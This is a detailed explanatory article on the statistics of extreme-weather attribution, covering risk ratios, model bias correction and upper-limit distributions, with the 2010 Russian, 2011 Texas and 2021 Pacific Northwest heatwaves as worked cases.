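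This matters for studies like the one of autumn 2000, where many of the plausible risk ratios are small. Risser and colleagues suggest widening the confidence interval to include the ocean's effect. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of a one-year estimate is:

total variance = sampling variance + variance between years

More runs reduce the sampling variance but not the variance between years. Suppose a study finds a risk ratio of 1.9 and the standard deviation between years, on the natural log scale, is 0.3 (an invented value). Even with unlimited runs, the 95% interval for a typical year would be about 1.1 to 3.4.

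Pall and colleagues argued that their result was less affected by this problem because earlier work had found that year-to-year ocean variations played only a minor part in the rain of autumn 2000. That supports using the 2000 ocean but does not show that another year would have given the same ratio. The design also assumes that emissions have not changed the frequency or strength of El Niño, an assumption that Risser and colleagues consider more doubtful for the tropics than for places like England.

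### A regression is not an experiment

A regression uses global temperatures that nobody controlled, unlike the greenhouse gas levels in a simulation. In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023), Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman tested whether the regression could show a human effect where none existed. They applied it to an 1,800-year simulation that kept greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and the sun at 1850 levels. They divided the simulation into 18 periods, each about as long as the observed records, and estimated α, the local change per degree of global change, for each.

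For heat extremes in south-eastern Australia, the median α was 4.9 °C per degree, although emissions played no part. The median was 1.1 in Siberia and about zero for drought in Madagascar. The most likely explanation for the Australian figure is that El Niño and similar variations greatly increase extreme heat there while slightly warming the globe. Global temperature is then not exogenous, in the sense used for the 2003 heatwave, and the regression wrongly attributes the effect of these variations to it.

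An error in α can greatly change the risk ratio. In the invented region, an α of 1.6 instead of 0.8 would raise the ratio from 4 to about 20.

However, the 4.9 figure does not measure the error in real studies. Global temperature barely changes in the simulation, so El Niño has a large influence on the slope. In the observed record, more than a degree of warming should be the main influence on the slope. When the same climate model included human emissions, the median α for Australia was only 0.4. The value estimated from observations is about 2, and Sherman and colleagues suspect that natural variability has inflated it. They acknowledge that their test without emissions is artificial and that global temperature is a reasonable proxy for human influence today.

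World Weather Attribution uses climate models as well as the regression because, according to its protocol, attributing an observed trend "can only be done with physical climate models". The protocol requires at least two models that reproduce the statistics of the extreme well enough. The researchers then take a weighted average of the modelled and observed results. They widen the uncertainty if the results differ by more than chance would explain, and they make no attribution statement if the observed and modelled trends are incompatible. In India, for example, models simulated strong warming of the year's hottest afternoon, while observations showed no trend. The models left out irrigation and probably underestimated the cooling effect of air pollution, so the researchers did not use them.

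This is a good reply to the charge of presenting a correlation as an attribution, and Sherman and colleagues accept that the initiative requires evidence from models. It answers the charge of bias less well, because the observed estimate still enters the average. If El Niño has inflated that estimate, the final risk ratio will also be too high. Sherman and colleagues propose adding an El Niño index to the regression and testing the method on simulations with and without emissions. The simulation test seems especially worthwhile, because it would show how large an effect the regression finds when emissions have had none.

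### Counterfactuals learned from data

Wildfire growth is difficult to simulate physically, so some researchers have turned to machine learning. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, examined this approach with data on 17,910 days of California wildfires between 2003 and 2020. They trained models to predict the probability that a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in one day, based on the environmental conditions recorded that day. They then replaced those conditions with a version adjusted to a pre-industrial climate using climate models, and compared the two predictions.

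The six models were about equally good at telling extreme days from ordinary ones. Given one of each, they would assign the extreme day the higher probability 86% to 89% of the time. But on a typical day of extreme growth, the largest of the six risk ratios was 4.66 times the smallest. On two thirds of such days, some models estimated that climate change had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it.

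Models can rank observed days equally well and still disagree about how the probability of one fire would change in cooler conditions. Chou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true risk ratio. A model's ranking ability was a poor guide to the size of its error (median correlation 0.19). Calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, was a much better guide (0.76). But this correlation fell to 0.36 when they replaced the pre-industrial climate with an extreme scenario for the end of this century, which differs far more from the training data.

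Estimates for all the fires together were much more stable. The largest aggregate risk ratio was only 1.18 times the smallest, and the direction of the effect was the same in every model. Combining the models gave a FAR of 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.097 to 0.27. Chou and colleagues recommend reporting aggregate estimates like this one instead of estimates for individual events. They warn that in a lawsuit over a single fire, each side could choose a model whose result supported its case.

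## The Russian heatwave of 2010: change in frequency and change in intensity

In 2010 western Russia had its hottest July since at least 1880, more than 5 °C above average. Daily temperatures passed 40 °C, according to the University of Oxford's *Russian heat wave 'had both manmade and natural causes'*, and the heatwave caused an estimated 55,000 deaths, cut the year's crop production by a quarter and cost more than $15 billion.

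In 2011, two groups of scientists published conclusions about the heatwave that seemed contradictory. Dole, Hoerling and colleagues, in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, concluded that it was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". Rahmstorf and Coumou, in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, estimated a probability of about 80% that the July record would not have occurred without warming. Both conclusions can be true, because the first is about how hot the month was and the second is about how often such a month occurs. The two groups also disagreed about how much the region had warmed.

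### "Mainly natural"

Dole and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could have anticipated the heatwave. Its immediate cause was a blocking high, an area of high pressure that stayed in place for weeks, drew subtropical air northwards and kept the sky clear. Drought probably made the heat worse. The ten hottest earlier Julys in the region had a similar but weaker pressure pattern, so the team asked whether warming or the state of the ocean had made the 2010 heatwave so extreme.

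They found no warming trend that could have done so. A straight line fitted to the region's July temperatures from 1880 to 2009 fell by 0.1 °C. They then ran two atmosphere models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and another 50 times each with average conditions for 1971–2000. The average of the 2010 runs showed far less heat than Russia experienced and no matching block. A few individual runs produced a similar block and similar heat, which suggested that chance variations in the weather could be enough. Forecasts started in early June showed no sign of unusual blocking, while those started in late June, when the block had already formed, roughly doubled its expected duration in July.

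Averaging 50 runs cancels most of the random weather and leaves the effect of the imposed conditions, so the design can reasonably estimate how much those conditions added to the temperature. It reveals little about how often extreme heat occurs. Dole and colleagues acknowledged that 50 runs were too few to measure changes in the tails of the distribution. Their comparison runs also used the climate of 1971–2000, which already contained part of the human-caused warming. In a release from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, Dole compared the warming signal to a quiet conversation under the roar of a noisy fan.

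### An 80% probability

Rahmstorf and Coumou counted record-high temperatures. In a climate without a trend, each of n years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the latest year has a 1/n chance of setting a record. With measurements going back to about 1880, each year from 2000 to 2009 would have had a chance of roughly 1 in 125, and the expected number of records in that decade would have been about 0.08.

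To include warming, they drew a smooth curve through Moscow's July temperatures and added random year-to-year variation. They repeated this 100,000 times and counted the records. According to the Potsdam Institute's *The Moscow heat wave of summer 2010*, the expected number for 2000–2009 rose to 0.41, against 0.079 without a trend:

(0.41 − 0.079) / 0.41 = 0.81

This is the formula for FAR, with expected numbers of records in place of probabilities. The ratio is about 5.

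Rahmstorf and Coumou left July 2010 out of the main calculation because such an extreme month would have steepened the trend they were using to explain it. Skeptical Science's *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming* reports that, with a century of data, the probability is 88% with 2010 included and 78% without it.

The calculation treats a record the same way whether it beats the old one by 0.1 °C or by 3 °C, so it does not depend on how hot July 2010 was. Its counterfactual is Moscow without the local warming trend, whatever caused that trend, so it also does not separate human from natural warming. Rahmstorf and Coumou relied on other research to link most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases.

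### How both can be true

The following year, Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, estimated both changes from the same simulations. Volunteers' computers ran an atmosphere model to produce 1,600 simulated Julys for the 1960s and 1,200 for the 2000s. Otto and colleagues scored each July on an index that combined temperature with the pressure pattern, and found two things:

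- A July as extreme as 2010 had a return period of 99 years in the 1960s and 33 years in the 2000s. The risk ratio is 3 and FAR is 0.67.
- A July with a return period of 33 years was about 1 °C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s.

July 2010 was more than 5 °C above the 1960s average, so the warming supplied at most about a fifth of the excess heat. The intensity of the heatwave was therefore mainly natural, but the frequency of such heat was not, because the change in climate accounted for two thirds of the risk of passing the 2010 threshold.

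One degree in five can account for two thirds of the risk because extreme heat becomes rarer so quickly as the temperature rises that most Julys above a high threshold are only just above it. Suppose warming adds exactly 1 °C to every July. The Julys that pass the threshold only because of warming are those that pass it by less than 1 °C. Here, they make up two thirds of all the Julys above the threshold.

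July 2010 is a special case because its own temperature set the threshold, so removing any warming would put that month below it. The two thirds refers to all Julys at least as extreme as 2010, which is why Otto and colleagues preferred to restate Rahmstorf and Coumou's result as 80% of the current risk being attributable to the trend.

"Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave" calls its numbers "illustrative only". The model was 3 °C too hot and needed correcting, and a comparison of two decades includes natural changes as well as human ones. The paper also used observations since 1950 to estimate the return period of the July 2010 temperature, which was about 1,000 years without the warming trend and about 250 years with it. The risk ratio of three to four agrees with the simulations, but the return periods are eight to ten times longer than in the simulations.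 There is therefore fair support for a rough tripling of the risk, but much less for any particular return period.

### Had the region warmed?

Otto and colleagues wrote that there was "no substantive contradiction" between the two earlier papers. This slightly overstates how well the papers agree. Such heatwaves would not have become more frequent if western Russia had not warmed and its summers had not become more variable, so the dispute about the trend still matters.

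In *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), a RealClimate blog post, Rahmstorf and Coumou gave two reasons why Dole and colleagues found no trend. One was an adjustment for urban heat, which lowered Moscow's long-term trend by 1.8 °C in every month even though the city's extra warmth occurs mostly in winter. The other was a straight-line trend fitted from 1880, which hides warming that began around 1980. Satellite data showed that July temperatures around Moscow rose by 1.4 °C between 1979 and 2009.

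*Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011), a draft reply from the team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), answered the first point well. Across 17 stations in the region, July had cooled slightly since 1880 with or without the adjustments. Moscow's unadjusted record showed 0.9 °C of warming, which was not typical of the region. But the reply again fitted straight-line trends over 130 years, so it did not answer the second point.

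Otto and colleagues used data from 1950 onward, which they considered more reliable, and found that the region's July temperature had risen about 1.9 ± 0.8 times as fast as the global average. They acknowledged that trends for a single month are very noisy. The evidence favours recent warming over none, but the risk ratio depends on the amount of warming, which is uncertain.

### One shift, many risk ratios

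Even if everyone agreed on the warming, the risk ratio would depend on how extreme an event they chose. For example, July temperatures in the invented region from the first section follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a July of 25 °C now has a return period of 100 years. Suppose warming has moved the curve up by 1 °C, or half a standard deviation, without changing its shape.

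Today 25 °C is 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve has 0.01 of its area beyond that point. Without warming the mean would be half a standard deviation lower, so the same 25 °C would be 2.826 standard deviations above it, with only 0.002354 of the area beyond. The risk ratio is:

0.01 / 0.002354 = 4.2

The same calculation for a milder and a more extreme July gives:

| Return period today | July temperature | Return period without warming | Risk ratio | FAR | Intensity change |
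|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 22.9 °C | 27 years | 2.7 | 0.63 | 1 °C |
| 100 years | 25.0 °C | 425 years | 4.2 | 0.76 | 1 °C |
| 1,000 years | 26.5 °C | about 6,000 years | 6.0 | 0.83 | 1 °C |

Warming has added the same 1 °C in every row, while the risk ratio more than doubles from the first row to the last. The reason is that the sides of a bell curve fall away ever more steeply, relative to their height, further from the mean. At a point z standard deviations above today's mean, today's curve is higher than the other one by a factor of:

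e^(0.5z + 0.125)

This factor grows without limit as z increases, and the ratio of the areas beyond that point grows with it.

Unlike a bell curve, an exponential tail gives the same risk ratio at every threshold. For example, if the probability of passing a threshold halves with each extra degree, a warming of 1 °C doubles that probability at every threshold, so the ratio is always 2. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) reports that many weather extremes come close to this, so a small error in measuring the event hardly changes their ratio. The hottest temperature of the year is an exception because it usually appears to have an upper limit. Near such a limit the ratio rises even faster than for a bell curve and can become infinite, as it did for the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021. Otto and colleagues also warned that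 the FAR of a heatwave depends on the choice of threshold, contrary to the assumption in the 2004 study of the European summer.

### Reading both answers from one graph

Climate scientists often plot temperature on the vertical axis and return period on the horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the return period by ten. For the invented region, the curve for today's climate passes through 22.9 °C at 10 years, 25.0 °C at 100 years and 26.5 °C at 1,000 years. The curve for the climate without warming has the same shape but lies 1 °C lower.

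The vertical gap between the curves is the change in intensity. The 100-year July has become 1 °C hotter, rising from 24.0 °C to 25.0 °C. The horizontal gap is the change in frequency. The return period of a 25.0 °C July has fallen from 425 years to 100, a risk ratio of 4.2. Otto and colleagues drew both gaps on their graph for Russia, with a vertical arrow of 1 °C and a horizontal arrow from 99 years to 33.

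The graph also shows why the ratio grows for rarer events. Today's curve rises 2.1 °C between 10 and 100 years but only 1.5 °C between 100 and 1,000 years. Where the curves are flatter, the same vertical gap between them corresponds to a wider horizontal gap, and so to a larger ratio.

### Which number to report

A farmer whose crop fails above 25 °C needs to know how often July will be that hot. The change in frequency shows this, but the change in intensity doesn't, because the same increase in intensity can come with very different increases in frequency. In the invented region, 1 °C of warming makes a 100-year July 4.2 times as frequent. If July temperatures there had a standard deviation of 1 °C instead of 2 °C, the same warming would make a 100-year July about 23 times as frequent.

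The risk ratio depends heavily on the far tail of the counterfactual distribution, where data are scarce or absent, and it can be enormous for a very rare event even if the warming is modest. The change in intensity stays finite and is easier to estimate, because moderate extremes can also be used to estimate it. For the rain that Hurricane Harvey dropped on Houston in 2017, van Oldenborgh and colleagues could only put a lower bound of about 9,000 years on the return period. But a fit to more than a century of lesser rainstorms along the Gulf Coast showed that such extremes had become 18% more intense (95% confidence interval 11% to 25%).

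Expressing the intensity change as a share of the event is riskier. The "fifth" for Russia is 1 °C divided by the departure from an average July, and the share would be different if the departure were measured from the previous record. The share also doesn't measure damage, because the last degree may do most of the harm if crops survive up to a certain temperature and then fail.

According to van Oldenborgh and colleagues, World Weather Attribution now estimates both the change in frequency and the change in intensity, with uncertainty ranges. It usually reports the risk ratio as its main result and often adds how many degrees hotter the heatwave has become.

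## The central United States heatwave of 2011: errors in the simulated climate

Texas and Oklahoma had their hottest summer on record in 2011, more than 3 °C above the 1961–1990 average. La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, had contributed to a severe drought that made the heat worse. Over a larger region of the central United States, summer daytime temperatures were 2.47 °C above average. *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements* (Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner, 2016) uses this event to show how to estimate a risk ratio when summer temperatures vary more in a climate model than in reality.

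The model in the 2004 study of the European heatwave simulated both the average and the variability of European summers remarkably well. According to Jeon and colleagues, such a close match is not possible with most models or for most kinds of extreme event.

### Matching the probability instead of the temperature

Jeon and colleagues used a single climate model, CCSM4, with five factual runs covering 1901–2012 and twelve 100-year stretches of simulated pre-industrial climate. A summer 2.47 °C above average was rare in the observations but fairly common in the factual runs, so using that temperature as the threshold would have given the risk ratio for a much less extreme kind of event.

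Their *quantile bias correction* defines the event inside the model by its rarity instead of its temperature. It has four steps:

1. They fitted an extreme value distribution to the observed summers, which gave the 2011 event a probability of 0.032, or a return period of about 31 years.
2. They found the temperature with the same probability in the factual runs, which was 4.84 °C above average.
3. They looked up the probability of exceeding 4.84 °C in the counterfactual runs, which was 0.000000015.
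4. They divided the first probability by the second, which gave a risk ratio of about 2.1 million.

Without the correction, p1 was 0.657, p0 was 0.132 and the ratio was about 5. World Weather Attribution also sets its thresholds by return period. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues report that correcting only the position of the model's distribution caused problems, because the event could end up above the distribution's upper limit.

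### Why the ratio reached two million

The distribution fitted to the counterfactual runs has an upper limit of about 4.98 °C, only 0.14 °C above the matched temperature. Because the two are so close, a small change in either greatly changes the ratio. The estimated ratio is about 500 for an event with a probability of 0.1 and infinite for one with a probability of 0.023. Jeon and colleagues therefore prefer to report a lower confidence bound, which stays finite and varies only from 12 to 17 over the same range. For the 2011 heatwave it is 16. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues have learned to avoid saying "at least" in such cases, because news reports tend to drop the words and present the lower bound as the most likely value.

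The 2.1 million figure also appears to contain an error. The fits group together each year's five factual runs and, separately, its twelve counterfactual runs, so the probabilities are for the hottest of five summers and the hottest of twelve. In the counterfactual runs, 20% of summers are more than 0.81 °C above average, but the published parameters of the fit give a probability of 91%. Converting both fits to single summers lowers the matched temperature to about 3.9 °C and the corrected ratio to about 400, and roughly triples the uncorrected ratio. The lower bound would also change because it comes from the same fits.

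The simulated warming is a more basic problem. For each degree of global warming, the fitted distribution of hot summers moves up by 1.4 °C in the model but by only 0.4 °C in the observations. The region has warmed so little that a distribution with no trend fitted the observations slightly better. Matching probabilities doesn't correct this, because the change from p1 to p0 still comes entirely from the model. With one degree of global warming and the observed shift of 0.4 °C, the risk ratio would be only about 2.2. That figure may be too low, since natural variability could have hidden part of the human effect, but the gap between 2.2 and 400 comes largely from the difference between simulated and observed warming, which the correction cannot resolve.

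Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the model simulating the relative change in probability correctly. They also warn that bias correction can hide serious errors. Because extreme heat in Texas and Oklahoma often accompanies La Niña, they suggest that correcting the model's El Niño and La Niña variations might be better than correcting its temperatures directly.

### What matching leaves uncorrected

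Even if a model warms by the right amount, matching probabilities removes only part of the error caused by a wrong spread. In the invented region, where warming has added 1 °C and the standard deviation is 2 °C, the correct risk ratio for the 100-year July of 25 °C is 4.2. A model could get the average and the warming right but have a standard deviation of only 1.4 °C.

In this model, a July of 25 °C has a return period of about 2,250 years with the warming and 37,000 years without it, a ratio of about 16. Matching probabilities means replacing 25 °C with the model's own 100-year July, 23.6 °C. This lowers the ratio to 8.5, which is still twice the correct value.

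The rest of the error remains because the ratio depends on how large the warming is compared with the spread. The warming of 1 °C is 0.5 of the true standard deviation but 0.71 of the model's. Stretching both simulated distributions by the same factor would also increase the warming to 1.4 °C and leave the ratio at 8.5. To get 4.2, the modeller has to widen the spread without changing the warming.

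A model with too much spread has the opposite error:

| Standard deviation in the model | Risk ratio at 25 °C | Risk ratio after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 °C | 16 | 8.5 |
| 2.0 °C (correct) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2.8 °C | 2.2 | 2.7 |

### Overconfident ensembles

An ensemble is *overconfident* if its spread is too small for the errors it makes, so that reality often falls outside the range of its runs. In *Attribution of extreme weather and climate events overestimated by unreliable climate simulations* (2016), Bellprat and Doblas-Reyes studied how this affects attribution. There are too few observed extremes for a thorough test, so they generated large numbers of artificial simulations and varied how reliable the probabilities were. Overconfident ensembles overestimated the attributable risk, as the model with too little spread does in the example above. They argued that real climate ensembles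 tend to be overconfident too. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where both worked, they still considered climate change an important factor in recent extremes.

Bellprat, Guemas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution*, then measured the reliability of models that attribution researchers use. Simulated probabilities are *reliable* if they match observed frequencies, which is called calibration in the wildfire study. The main test used 15 factual runs of HadGEM3-A, an atmosphere model supplied with observed sea temperatures. The event was a June–August season hot enough to occur once in five years.

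For each year from 1960 to 2010, the fraction of runs above the threshold gave the simulated probability. Bellprat and colleagues sorted the years into five groups by this probability and compared it with how often the event had really happened in each group:

reliability = 1 − sum over groups of (n/N) × (observed frequency − simulated probability)²

Here n is the number of years in the group and N is the total, 51. A perfect score is 1. Because the formula squares the differences, a model can have large errors and still score high. If its probabilities were all wrong by 0.3, it would score 0.91.

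They also ranked each year's observation among the 15 runs. If the observation behaved like a sixteenth run, it would be hotter or colder than all the others in about one year in eight. At a grid point in Sudan, it fell outside their range more often than that. The runs there rose and fell together from year to year because they shared the same sea temperatures, and they differed too little from one another in any single year. For 2003, the uncorrected ensemble gave a FAR close to 1 for an event that would occur once in five years without human influence.

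Adding runs or models did not solve the problem. Reliability was also low in parts of the world in a 100-run ensemble and in a set of four atmosphere models. Bellprat and colleagues suspect a flaw that the models share or a weakness in the experimental design.

### Calibrating the ensemble

Weather forecasters routinely correct overconfident ensembles, a step also known as *calibration*. Bellprat and colleagues adapted one of their methods. They split each simulated temperature into three parts and gave each its own correction factor:

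corrected temperature = γ × long-term trend + α × year-to-year variation shared by the runs + β × the run's difference from the ensemble average

The factor γ is the observed trend divided by the simulated one. The other two factors depend on the size of the observed variations and how well the ensemble average follows them. One of these, β, often widens the spread. Because the factors are separate, the correction can widen the spread without increasing the warming. Bellprat and colleagues corrected the trend only in the factual ensemble, because there are no observations of the counterfactual world.

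Calibration greatly improved the ranks in Sudan and lowered FAR there. Elsewhere, FAR fell in many regions but rose in others, including central Europe and Brazil. Bellprat and colleagues mapped these changes instead of giving one global figure for the inflation. Correcting the year-to-year response mattered most in the tropics, and correcting the trend in the mid-latitudes. A test on June–August rainfall, using a 1-in-10-year event, gave consistent results.

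The 2016 warning about overestimation therefore holds when simulations have too little spread, but it does not mean that every published FAR is too high. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research centre, notes that a substantial human contribution to extremes such as heatwaves remains after calibration.

The correction to the trend assumes that the whole difference between the observed and simulated 50-year trends comes from an error in the model's response to human influence. This assumption is hard to check. Bellprat and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the model is given the observed sea temperatures, so slow natural changes in the ocean affect both trends. Slow changes in the winds could still make the two trends differ.

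### Where models warm too slowly

Errors in the simulated climate also matter in Western Europe. *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated* (Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues, 2023) found that the hottest day of summer there warmed by 3.4 °C per degree of global warming between 1950 and 2022. Only 4 of 273 simulations, from 36 models, had a larger trend.

To find out how much of the trend came from changes in the winds, they replaced each day's temperatures with those from another day with a similar circulation pattern, adjusted to the same level of global warming. Any trend that remained had to come from changes in how often each pattern occurred. These changes accounted for 0.8 °C of the 3.4 °C trend, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.4 °C, and more frequent southerly winds explained most of this contribution. None of the 170 simulations they could analyse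 this way had as large a warming trend from circulation changes.

Vautard and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be partly right. Human influence may have changed the winds in a way the models miss, in which case risk ratios from models are too low. Or the winds may vary naturally over decades more than the models simulate. The human effect in the models could then be about right, and the observed trend would exaggerate it. Models with too little natural variability would also tend to produce risk ratios that are too high, as in the worked example. The mismatch could therefore mean that the published ratios are too low or too high.

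Noest, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The role of atmospheric circulation changes*, looked at spring in the same region. Between 1950 and 2014 the hottest spring day warmed by 2.9 °C per degree of global warming, compared with an average of 1.7 °C in 105 runs of two models. Ten of one model's 50 runs matched the observed trend, and none of the other's 55 did. The summer explanation may not apply to spring, because in four of the eight runs they could check, circulation contributed more to the trend in the hottest day than it did in the observations.

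The problem extends beyond Europe. Kornhuber et al. (2024), in *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations*, found several regions where extreme heat is increasing faster than models predicted. But Vautard and colleagues also found areas, including the Sahara and northern Scandinavia, where most simulations warm faster than observed, so no single adjustment would correct the models everywhere.

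### When to reject a model

World Weather Attribution tries to remove poor models before calculating a risk ratio. As van Oldenborgh and colleagues describe it, a model has to pass three tests:

- It must be able to represent the extreme in principle. For hurricanes this requires a grid of about 25 km.
- Its extremes must have statistics compatible with the observed ones. The researchers compare the spread and the shape of the fitted distributions, after allowing for an error in the average.
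- The weather that produces the extremes should be realistic.

For small-scale extremes, the second test often eliminates half the models. One family of models produced desert temperatures well above 70 °C, and a large group never simulated more than 200–300 mm of rain in a day. In a study of the Mediterranean heatwave of 2017, every available model with a fine enough grid had about twice the observed variability, so none passed. Jeon and colleagues instead corrected a model with excessive variability. The worked example supports rejecting a model when the error is that large, because matching probabilities leaves much of the error in place.

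The researchers are more cautious about rejecting a model for its trend, and do so only if the mismatch is clearly caused by an error in the model, for example if other models reproduce the observed trend well. Otherwise they keep the model and deal with the disagreement when they combine the results. This is sensible where natural variability could explain the mismatch, but a model that simulates the human effect incorrectly can also pass.

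Van Oldenborgh and colleagues accept that a model must pass the tests but may still produce the right statistics for the wrong reasons. If no model passes, as happened with the 2017 floods in Sri Lanka, World Weather Attribution either abandons the study or publishes only the results from observations. The 2026 National Academies committee saw room for better modelling of every type of event, including those that scientists understand best.

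## The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021: probabilities beyond the observed record

In late June 2021, temperatures in the north-western United States and western Canada rose 16 to 20 °C above normal. The village of Lytton set a Canadian record of 49.6 °C, and a wildfire destroyed it the next day. Heat-related deaths are estimated at 619 in British Columbia and about 300 in Washington and Oregon combined.

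Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, concluded that such a heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change, and at least 150 times rarer. They followed World Weather Attribution's protocol and defined the event by the temperature on the hottest day of the year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. It reached 39.7 °C in 2021, while the previous record, in data going back to 1950, was 34.0 °C. Because 2021 was so far above every other year, the estimates of p1 and p0 depended heavily on how the researchers treated that single data point.

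### A distribution with an upper limit

Researchers usually describe yearly maxima with the *generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution*. Just as the average of many random values tends to follow a bell curve, the largest of many tends to follow a GEV distribution:

P(yearly maximum ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets the position of the distribution and the scale σ sets its spread. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. A positive shape makes very large extremes more common and sets no limit on them. At zero there is still no limit, but the tail is thinner. If the shape is negative, as it usually is for heat, the distribution stops at:

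upper limit = μ − σ/ξ

With a scale of 1.7 °C, for example, the limit is 4.25 °C above μ if the shape is −0.4, and 8.5 °C above μ if the shape is −0.2. The fitted curve gives any temperature above the limit a probability of zero, but the atmosphere may be able to exceed that limit.

In World Weather Attribution's regression, μ rises with global temperature while the scale and shape stay constant, so warming raises μ and the upper limit by the same amount.

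### Three ways to treat one data point

Philip and colleagues first fitted the distribution without 2021, which avoids bias when researchers have chosen a region because of the event. The fit described the years up to 2020 very well, but its shape parameter was about −0.4 and its upper limit in the climate of 2021 was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. Under this fit, a temperature of 39.7 °C had zero probability with or without warming, so the risk ratio was 0/0, which is undefined.

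They then rejected every distribution with an upper limit below 39.7 °C, which took account of the fact that the heatwave had happened without including its temperature in the fit. This changed the shape parameter to about −0.2 and made the fit to the earlier years noticeably worse. The estimated return period in today's climate was 10,000 years or more.

When the researchers fitted the distribution to all the data, including 2021, the return period fell to about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They used this version for their main result, although they found none of the three versions fully satisfying. In support of this choice, they had based the study area's boundaries on population and terrain, not on where the heat was greatest. But they acknowledged that they had studied this region because of its exceptional temperatures.

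All three fits treat 2021 as a rare draw from the same distribution as other years. Philip and colleagues also considered whether dry soil or some other feedback could have amplified the heat in a way that it had not in earlier heatwaves. In that case, earlier years would be a poor guide to the probability of the event. The evidence was inconclusive. The soil was dry but not extremely so, and the pressure pattern was too ordinary to explain the record on its own. A rough calculation made chance seem a plausible explanation. The heat covered about one sixtieth of the world's land, so if each area of that size has such a heatwave once in 1,000 years, one will occur somewhere about every 15 years.

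### Where infinite ratios come from

With 2021 included, Philip and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 390 relative to a climate 1.2 °C cooler (their table gives 350). The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.2 to infinity, which corresponds to a FAR between 0.69 and 1. They also fitted long records from a weather station in or near each city, and there the best estimate of the ratio was infinite every time:

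| City | Previous record | 2021 | Return period today (lower bound) | Risk ratio (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | 41.7 °C | 46.7 °C | 700 years (70) | infinite (6) |
| Seattle | 39.4 °C | 42.2 °C | 300 years (40) | infinite (7) |
| Vancouver | 37.6 °C | 41.4 °C | 1,000 years (70) | infinite (170) |

The risk ratio becomes infinite when the event is above the upper limit of temperatures without warming but below the limit with warming. In the Portland fit, warming has raised both the hottest day of the year and its upper limit by 3.4 °C. Today's limit has to be above 46.7 °C because the fit includes that temperature, but the limit without warming is below it. The event's probability is therefore small in today's climate (p1) and exactly zero without warming (p0), so p1/p0 is infinite.

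The shape parameter determines whether the event falls between the limits, and 70 or 80 yearly maxima give only a rough estimate of it. The table below shows a simplified calculation for the whole region. It uses the approximate scale of 1.7 °C and warming of 3.1 °C from the fit that includes 2021, and sets today's return period at exactly 1,000 years.

| Shape | Risk ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.84 |
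| −0.05 | 16 | 0.94 |
| −0.10 | 92 | 0.99 |
| −0.15 | 18,000 | above 0.999 |
| −0.20 | infinite | 1 |

Philip and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the shape parameter runs from −0.5 to 0, so the shape in every row is compatible with their estimate. A FAR of 1 would therefore suggest more certainty than the data support.

### What a count of zero can show

The same problem arises in an ensemble if the event never occurs in the counterfactual runs. Researchers commonly measure uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the estimate varies. Paciorek and colleagues point out that the bootstrap fails here, because every redraw from runs without an event also contains no event. But a zero count still limits how large p0 can plausibly be, which gives a lower bound on the risk ratio.

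Suppose the invented region from the first section has 400 simulated Julys in each world, and that 4 are hot in the factual world and none in the counterfactual world. If the true risk ratio is r and hot Julys are rare, each hot July has a probability of r/(1 + r) of coming from the factual ensemble. The probability that all four come from it is:

[r/(1 + r)]^4

This is at least 5% only if r is at least 0.9, so the 95% lower bound on the ratio is 0.9. The best estimate is infinite, but the simulations do not rule out that warming makes no difference. If the counts were 40 and 0, the best estimate would still be infinite, but the lower bound would be 13.

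Paciorek and colleagues recommend methods based on the same principle, which keep every risk ratio that a test on the observed counts would not reject. They applied two of these methods to the Texas heat of March to August 2011, using 400 factual and 400 counterfactual runs. Two factual runs and no counterfactual runs were as hot as the real event, which was 2.62 °C above average. One method gave a lower bound of 0.74 for the risk ratio, and the other, the *likelihood ratio* method, gave 1.04. When they lowered the threshold to 2.0 °C, 43 factual runs and still no counterfactual runs reached it, and the lower bounds rose to 16 and 31.

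They also fitted an extreme value distribution to the hottest runs, which let them use runs that came close to the threshold. This raised the likelihood ratio bound for the real event from 1.04 to 12.8. But in simulations where they knew the true ratio, likelihood ratio intervals tended to be too short, so these bounds may be somewhat too high.

Philip and colleagues used the bootstrap, which does not break down completely with a fitted distribution because each redraw of the yearly maxima gives a slightly different curve. But some redraws can still produce infinite risk ratios, so Paciorek and colleagues prefer the likelihood ratio method for such fits.

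### From infinity to "at least 150"

For their main result, Philip and colleagues combined the observations with 21 sets of climate model runs. In each set they found the temperature with a return period of 1,000 years today. This temperature ranged from 30 °C to 43 °C across the sets. The best estimates of the risk ratio ranged from 1.9 to infinity, and nine of the 21 were infinite.

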